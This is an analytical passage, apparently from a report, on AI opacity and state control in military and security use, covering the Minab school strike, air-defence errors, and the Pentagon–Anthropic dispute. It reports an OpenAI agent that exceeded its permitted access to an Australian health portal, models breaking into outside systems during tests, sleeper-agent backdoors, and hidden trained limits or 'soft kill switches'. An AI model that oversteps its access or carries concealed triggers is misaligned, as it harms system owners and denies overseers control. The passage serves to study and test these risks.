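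Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. In strikes that AI helped to plan, harm above a fixed threshold could be presumed illegal unless the army showed otherwise, or the law could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. An enemy might respond by moving its forces among civilians. The proposal would at least make officials decide how much destruction they want. Under the test of control, that decision is part of setting the aim, and a state gives up some control if it attacks whatever its software can find.

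### What outsiders can find out

In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. Central Command's technology chief said that month that the AI system Maven had helped find targets for US raids. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was used in this strike, a spokesperson first said there was no sign that it was, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology chief had described.

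If that is true, the military cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI either. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Better records are possible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products.

Statements that hurt the speaker's own case, such as the Pentagon's 60% accuracy figure and the admission about al-Rawi, deserve the most weight. Palantir's productivity claims and the Israeli army's denials about Lavender are weaker evidence because both organisations have something to gain. Anonymous officers' accounts are also weaker until someone confirms them, though they are more credible when the officers describe their own careless work. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour,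 but it does not measure rigour and relied partly on Palantir's documents.

A government could publish the share of names its reviewers reject, which would be useful and would not reveal any target. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, as the 2024 reports claimed for Lavender, and reviewers approve 99% of the list, they have caught at most one in ten errors.

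## Investigations of failures involving automated systems

Armed forces seldom publish records showing how often AI leads them to the wrong target, but a serious enough mistake can make them reconstruct a single decision in detail. Investigators and reporters have done this for a US strike on an Iranian school, for air defence crews who shot down allied and civilian aircraft, and for an AI agent that got into an Australian government system. If any of these failures would still have happened with software that anyone could read, opacity did not cause it.

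### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg has published the fullest account of how the school became a target, based on interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. It ran in September as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Together with other reports, it gives this sequence:

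1. US intelligence classified the site as military at a time when it was part of the compound.
2. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote them down in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the main database that target planners use, so the classification stayed the same.
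4. In February 2026, negotiations with Iran collapsed, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.
5. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. Their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

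The broken link in the third step was part of a wider problem. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing faults in the system. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the entry.

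The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 175, and Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168. Later, more careful counts are lower. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), which identifies victims by name, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found independent sources for nearly all the names on the prosecutor's list.

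The planners used imagery that was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. But the walls were up by 2017 and the play markings were visible in 2018, so an image from 2019 should also have shown a school, unless its quality was poor. The planners may have needed a fresh review of the old imagery more than they needed newer imagery.

Any list of buildings goes out of date. As an illustration, suppose that each year 0.5% of the military buildings on a list pass into civilian use. After $t$ years without a review, the share that are now civilian is

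$$p=1-0.995^t$$

After seven years, about 3.4% of the entries would be out of date, or 34 buildings on a list of 1,000. With a thorough review every year, the number would never exceed about five. A card index would go out of date at the same rate, though planners using one would probably have taken much longer to choose 1,000 targets.

### People, old data or AI

The first reports blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a fixed site, which planners would have chosen in advance,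 probably from a list US Central Command had built over decades. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the old data was a cause but named others. They said the order for a huge opening attack had shortened the time for checking targets, the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff, and some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven.

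Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its main sources worked on the inquiry and had months of evidence, whereas Albergotti's were partly describing how targeting normally works. But all of these sources are anonymous, and military officials may prefer to share the blame with a supplier. The two accounts also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both humans and AI could have contributed, because relying too much on software is a human mistake.

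Nothing published so far establishes that an AI system selected the school on its own, according to The New Indian Express. AI may still have affected the site's priority. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has said publicly whether Claude or a simpler scoring rule moved this site up the list. If it was Claude, that step was opaque, but the opacity probably made little difference. The planners wanted to cripple the Guard's naval division, so a readable rule would also have ranked a building listed as one of the division's facilities near the top.

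Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the pictures or an internet search could have revealed the school. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A program that looked up every target in public maps and directories might well have found it too. But this is an argument for a particular check, which someone has to decide to build and run. Older image classifiers often confused schools with other buildings, and a model that used only images of the roof might have done no better than the analysts.

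Mistaken strikes also occurred before the military put language models into Maven. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier attacks in Afghanistan. A US attack on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and a strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians in 2021.

### The alarm that staff expected

The most specific evidence about reliance on AI is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. Maven apparently did not make this check, and it is unclear why the staff expected it to. Palantir responded that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting faulty intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for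 the data, and that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

Being wrong about what a model checks is a different problem from not knowing how it reached its output. Staff could have learned whether Maven checked the age of its records without tracing a neural network. Palantir had people with high-level security clearances in Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and they or the company's engineers could presumably have answered the question. Staff could also have entered a few records they knew to be wrong and seen whether the system issued a warning.

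The false belief was dangerous because people who expect an alarm take silence as good news. Suppose a share $p$ of the targets are stale and an alarm catches a share $d$ of those, with no false alarms. The chance that a target is stale when no alarm has sounded is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With the 3.4% risk from the earlier illustration, an alarm that caught 90% of stale records would leave a risk of about 0.35% for each target it passed. Without an alarm, the risk would remain 3.4%, so staff who wrongly believed they had such an alarm would have thought each target about ten times safer than it was. A reviewer who made this mistake would have felt less need to search for the school online, and a commander further along might have felt less need too, assuming that the reviewer had already looked.

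Even if Palantir's denial is correct, reliance on Maven may have contributed to the failure. The software could have worked as the contract required while its users skipped a check because they thought it was automatic. Palantir's position would be weaker if its training or sales material had encouraged this belief, and stronger if the screen had shown the date of the last review beside each target. Neither the material nor the screen is public.

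Opacity may have played a smaller part in creating the belief. Software that summarises documents and ranks targets in fluent prose might seem to understand the files in a way that a simple filing program does not, and its users may then assume it has made the checks a careful colleague would make. An experiment could test this hypothesis by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty records, one through a plain search tool and the other through an AI assistant, and asking them which checks they thought the software had made.

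After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. According to a person familiar with the work, these features have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many stale records they miss. Opacity could also matter more now, because staff will have good reason to expect a warning, and if a language model does the checking, nobody can predict which kinds of error it will overlook. Officers would need to test it regularly with records that contain known mistakes.

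### Checks that people left out

Two other safeguards, neither involving AI, might have caught the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used "target vetting", an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this procedure on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti writes that in the last day or two before a strike, reviewers who notice something odd can also ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. Nobody has said whether anyone did so for Minab.

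No one on the civilian protection staff reviewed the site either. Such reviews were not required but had become routine. Officials said this one did not happen partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the group out of the planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

Reviews protect against a wrong record only if reviewers check it against other evidence. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing that the building was a school, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. If each only checked that the paperwork agreed with the database, all five would miss it every time. If people had mostly been confirming the same entry, one would expect high confidence at every stage.

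The skills needed for a proper check had also been declining for a long time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He helped create Maven, so he might be inclined to blame staffing rather than software. But if his dates are right, the decline began well before AI could have caused it.

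### The UN's finding and the Pentagon's silence

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the building. According to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was military went beyond negligence. In its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

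The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The hardest part to establish is what US forces knew. One analyst knew about the changes in 2019, but the reports of high confidence suggest that the reviewers did not know this building was a school. The case for recklessness is stronger for the list as a whole. The auditors' warnings were six years old, and some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so senior officials had reason to know, even without understanding any AI, that a list of 1,000 sites would contain some bad entries.

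The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July President Trump doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Yet some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US missiles had hit the school, and the inquiry was nearly complete months before Bloomberg described it. In October, top officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

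Lawmakers have tried to force the release of the final report on Minab. A provision in the House defence bill would give it to one committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. But the House bill's 30 days do not start while the Pentagon maintains that the inquiry is still open. Secrecy is the main reason outsiders can't learn the full story of Minab, and Congress can reduce that secrecy by law.

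### Aircraft that crews misidentified

Two older cases involved the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can identify a radar contact automatically from data such as its position, its speed and its reply to a "friend or foe" signal. Depending on the setting, the operator must approve each shot or can only stop one that the system has begun. People wrote the rules these systems followed, and no neural network made the identifications, so opacity in the strict sense could not have caused the errors.

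During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system misclassified two allied aircraft and the Army shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and the person did, according to a 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training drilled crews by rote when it should have taught judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews reason to trust it.

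In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. It concluded that a series of human and machine failures had combined, and that the system's operating methods, displays and software were badly suited to the mission.

A classifier that works well in one war can do badly in another, even if its rules stay the same. In a hypothetical example, Patriot correctly flags 95% of enemy missiles and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 friendly flights. With 200 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, it flags 190 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft, so about one alert in ten is wrong. With 20 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, it flags 19 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft, so more than half of the alerts are wrong. A crew that knew every line of the program could still be surprised by this, because the share of false alerts depends on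 what is flying. They would need someone to tell them how the mix had changed, and enough time to check each alert against another source.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of error in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

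Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the machine was showing them, though the crew are often said to have overruled it. A crew that misreads the altitude under fire needs a clearer display or a second person whose only job is to read it out, whereas one that sees the right answer and rejects it needs better reasons to trust the system.

The Army and the Navy had taught their crews different attitudes to automation. The Army encouraged crews to let Patriot work quickly. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact and warned that the equipment might fail. But three years after the Vincennes shootdown, a Navy training manual still told crews to treat a contact as an enemy if time was short and they had received no correct friend-or-foe reply. That rule could be as deadly to an airliner as blind trust in a machine.

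Both services have also used these systems successfully for decades, so a few disasters cannot show whether trusting or doubting the system is safer. That comparison would require knowing how often Patriot crews were right to follow the system and Aegis crews were right to doubt it, and nobody investigates those cases.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was using for research gained unauthorized access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal for health statistics. The agent exceeded its permitted access while carrying out a task, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident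 on 24 September.

The government's investigation found that the agent had not compromised patients' confidential data. Officials took the portal offline and moved the information to a more secure system. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including stronger cybersecurity for its agencies, compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to the criminal law.

Three things went wrong, and opacity could explain only the last. The portal had a weakness, which a human intruder or a simple program might also have used. The Australian authorities learned of the intrusion about three months late. The agent did something that OpenAI had not authorised, and public accounts do not explain why. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company found different causes in different models and no single root cause, so OpenAI may have had similar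 trouble explaining its agent's conduct. It may instead have found an ordinary fault, such as a badly written instruction or an access limit that nobody enforced.

UA.News does not report when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so the reason for the delay is unclear. If the company knew in June and kept quiet, a legal duty to report would have given Australia warning months earlier. If it found out only in September, a duty to report would not have helped, and the remedy would be a duty to monitor agents while they work.

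The recommendation on criminal law addresses the problem of intent. Hacking laws commonly depend on it, and apparently nobody intended to enter the portal. A Monash University professor quoted by UA.News argues that a legitimate task does not excuse unauthorised actions, and that an agent should stop where access is closed to it. But a court cannot punish an agent, so lawmakers would have to decide what care a company must take before deploying one.

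The case matters more for national security than one would expect from the files involved. Australia had not chosen, bought or used this agent, so the safeguards a state puts around its own AI did not help. Deterrence would not have helped either, because it works on people considering an attack. The government could protect itself only with ordinary security and whatever duties it could impose on a foreign company.

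Another runaway agent from a laboratory might enter a defence network during a crisis, and officials could mistake it for a spy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, probably linked to the Chinese government, had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers chose the targets, and the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. From inside the victim's network, a runaway agent could look much like one used by a state, and if the company took three months to report the accident, officials would have to guess which it was.

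This incident shows that a country can face unpredictable AI behaviour inside its own systems even if it does not rely on AI. It is a single case in a statistics portal, so it is not evidence of how often agents do such things or how many intrusions go unreported.

### Where control broke down

The table applies the four-part test of control to each case. The last column shows whether a readable program would have failed in the same way.

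| Case | Set the aim | Foresee the behaviour | Detect the error in time | Override or replace | Same failure with a readable program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Yes | No, some staff expected a check that did not exist | No | Yes, reviewers could remove a target | Very probably |
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, but with rules that suited another mission | Only in part | No | Yes, at least where a person had to approve the shot | Yes, people had written the rules |
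| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Yes, Aegis worked as designed | No, the crew misread the display | Yes | Yes, people had written the rules |
| Australian portal | No | No | No | Only by closing the portal | Unknown |

In the military cases, people usually had the power to stop the attack but did not use it because they did not know anything was wrong, so more authority over the software would not have helped. They needed information that did not depend on the same record or display, such as the school's website at Minab, another radar for the Patriot crews, or a calmer colleague reading out the altitude on the Vincennes.

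Foresight failed at Minab because the staff were wrong about a basic function of the product. A page of plain instructions or an afternoon of tests could have corrected them, and better interpretability would not fix this kind of failure. With the Australian portal, foresight may have failed because nobody can yet reliably predict what a capable agent will do when something blocks its task.

This record probably understates the role of opacity. Investigators can identify a stale database entry by reading it, but if a network ranks the wrong building highly for reasons nobody can trace, the inquiry may record an operator's error or no cause at all. The Patriot and Aegis cases also provide little evidence of how much extra harm opaque systems do, because neither system was opaque. They do show that some failings now associated with AI, including blind approval and misread screens, can be just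 as deadly in systems without AI.

The Pentagon could settle part of the question for Minab if it has kept the version of Maven it used in February and its input data. It could rerun the planning with the analyst's 2019 note in the main database and see whether the school drops off the target list. Then it could restore the old entry, remove the language model and check whether the school is still a first-day target. If adding the note removes the school and removing the model changes nothing, the fault lies in the record and with the people who should have checked it. If the school falls well down the list without the model, investigators would have to ask why the model ranked it so high, and they might not be able to find out.

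## Disputes over who controls the models a state depends on

To rerun its planning for the Minab strike, the Pentagon would need the version of Claude it reportedly used within Maven in February, and Claude belongs to a private company, Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. They had quarrelled with the company over who sets the limits on what a model may do. This problem is harder for most countries because their suppliers are abroad.

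### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these bans as a security risk at the time, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

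The same order gives this sequence of events:

1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.
2. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract terms. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.
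3. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans.
4. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
5. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in law.
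6. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

### How the government's argument changed

The government's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

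Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it has no such access and that there was no "kill switch", according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

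The government then dropped the claim about access and argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model, which the Pentagon's tests might miss. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's complaint about "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification". But the new argument was stronger, because Anthropic openly trains limits into its models.

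There was little evidence that such limits had harmed government work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The first case shows that a trained limit can block legitimate official work, but neither case shows that Anthropic hid such a limit.

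Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had a reasonable objection, because requiring an officer to phone a company during an attack gives the company a say in the decision, even if it meant the call as a concession.

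### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

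On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not apply to a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's own conduct counted against it, because Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close here". She added that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

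Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the appeals case, objects that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not obviously justify barring the company from work for agencies with no role in national security, as Trump's order did.

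The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

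Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a threat for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Henderson's objection is strong because nearly every software supplier would fail the majority's test, so it does little to identify the dangerous ones.

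The different wording of the two laws explains most of the conflict between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about free speech. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals judges reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations failed. Lin saw no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing does not settle the disagreement because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals judges' view because it tied the penalty to the contract. However, the government said in a later filing that the fear of secret changes to Claude would have remained regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. This supports Lin's view, since accepting the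 terms would not have removed that fear.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it.

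### Opacity or ordinary supplier power

Most of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the power of any supplier whose product is hard to replace. If Claude had been a readable program with one line that blocked autonomous strikes, Anthropic could still have refused to sell a version without that line and given up the contract. The Pentagon would have had to accept the limit, find another supplier or try to force the company to comply, as it did with the real Claude.

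States that fear secret limits in a model have trouble checking for them because the model is opaque. Inspectors could search a readable program for the line of code that imposes a limit, but they have to look for a trained limit by testing the model, and their chances of finding it depend on whether they know where to look. If a hidden limit affects one request in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time.

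A limit on autonomous weapons is much easier to find. Even if it blocked only one in five requests about them, 30 test requests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. Anthropic had announced its two limits, so the Pentagon knew what to test for. Opacity would mainly make it harder to find limits on subjects that nobody suspected.

The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic but kept buying from its competitors. Lin concluded that the only remaining difference was trust. A buyer who cannot inspect a product must rely more on the seller's good faith. But the buyer learns little about what a model will do from a contract that permits "all lawful uses", because a supplier could sign it and still train limits into the model, on purpose or by accident.

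Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates to Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the undisputed fact in the California case that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

The Pentagon could measure how much more risk a trained limit poses when it is secret. One team would train hidden limits into copies of a model, and the usual testers would examine the copies without being told about the limits. If the testers found nearly all of them, the government's fallback argument would be much weaker. If they found few, the problem would apply to every supplier, so excluding one company would not solve it.

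Better testing could also have narrowed the original dispute. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former AI chief of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants the government to approve models for particular uses based on statistical tests, instead of declaring them safe in general. The government could then use test results to determine whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Testing could not settle the surveillance dispute in the same way, because Anthropic was partly worried that the model would do surveillance too well.

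The United States had other suppliers at home. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, but it kept using Claude during the transition. The United States allowed itself six months to remove the model, which suggests that a state can replace its supplier, but not in the middle of a crisis.

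### When the supplier is abroad

Gupta writes about "middle powers", states that want military AI but cannot build all the necessary chips, data centres and models. A ministry in such a state can test a foreign model and read the contract, but it often cannot find out what the developer trained the model to prioritise or refuse, or whose strategic assumptions shaped its answers. Those assumptions could matter a great deal, since the models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark gave some countries more aggressive advice than others.

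Some of this dependence is older than AI. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. France could end this secrecy by handing over the code. If a developer handed over a large neural network, the model would no longer be secret, but the state still could not explain how it works.

A foreign supplier can also refuse service when a state most needs it. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea because SpaceX had decided not to activate its Starlink satellite service there. During the 2026 war with Iran, the company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request. Neither case involved an AI model, but a company that hosts a model could do the same.

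Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the model's replies, quietly lowers its accuracy or substitutes an older version. A customer can easily time the replies, but a small loss of accuracy is harder to notice. A ministry would need about 155 test questions before the change and 155 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% correct answers to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a fall to 87%, it would need about 1,400 each time. The test also works only if the supplier cannot tell the test questions from real ones.

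Gupta sees the Anthropic dispute as proof that a government can force its AI companies to comply, and adds that a foreign ministry would have no comparable protection in US courts. The dispute only partly supports this, since Anthropic kept its two bans and one court ruled in its favor. The Pentagon was also demanding more access for itself, not telling the company to cut off an ally. Planet Labs is a closer precedent because it restricted what the rest of the world could see when its government asked. A state would not avoid this risk by using Chinese suppliers, because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to cooperate with the security services.

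China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems that China's essential services run on, NDTV reports. Chen's job gives him a reason to stress foreign threats, but Mythos 5 had already broken into real systems during a test. A national model would not protect a country from a foreign model it never bought, as in the Australian portal case.

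### Behaviour that depends on politics

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center's evaluators work for a rival government, but anyone can repeat this kind of test because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

The same year, the US security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a programming request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though those subjects had nothing to do with the code. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow official positions. Either way, a government that used R1 to write software could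 have ended up with less secure software.

A developer could also build hidden behaviour into a model on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The result shows that a hidden trigger can survive later training, but it is not evidence that any state has put one into a model it exports.

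A ministry can look for triggers by sending the same task in two versions that differ only in a country, a party or a place name. If the rate of flawed answers rose from 20% in one version to 30% in the other, the ministry would need about 230 tasks in each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Choosing what to vary is difficult, because a ministry would probably think to test the names of its own cities and its rivals' leaders, but not every date or phrase that might matter.

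### What each remedy would change

Governments have several ways to reduce their dependence on a foreign supplier. They mostly protect access to a model or control over its version:

| Remedy | Who can cut off access? | Who controls the version? | What does it reveal about behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | The national developer, or foreign suppliers of chips and cloud services | The state, if it owns the model or has the right contract | The training records, if the developer keeps and shares them |
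| Downloaded weights | Nobody, for a copy on the state's own computers | The state | Internal activity, which engineers can partly read |
| Several suppliers | Each supplier, though the others may continue | The suppliers | Cases where the models disagree |
| State-run routing layer | The suppliers behind it | The suppliers, unless the state hosts the models | Changes over time and between versions of a question |

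National AI programmes often replace one dependence with another. Gupta writes that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, although India presents itself as a creator of AI. The 38,000 graphics processors in its national programme are all foreign hardware. Domestic computers keep working if a foreign cloud company withdraws, but they still need replacement chips, and an enemy can bomb them, as Iranian drones did to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A national developer may also refuse its government's terms, as one did in the United States.

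The main benefit of a national model is that the state can know how it was trained. Officials could insist on seeing the training data and could choose which requests the model should refuse. They would have to weigh this against any loss of quality, because a less capable domestic model might make more mistakes than a foreign one whose answers express unwelcome opinions.

Downloading a model's weights is cheaper for a state than training its own model, and nobody can remotely switch off or alter the copy. The state can keep using the same version, test it in secret and retrain it for its own work. A downloaded model can also be more useful if it has looser restrictions. NDTV reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted US models proved less useful.

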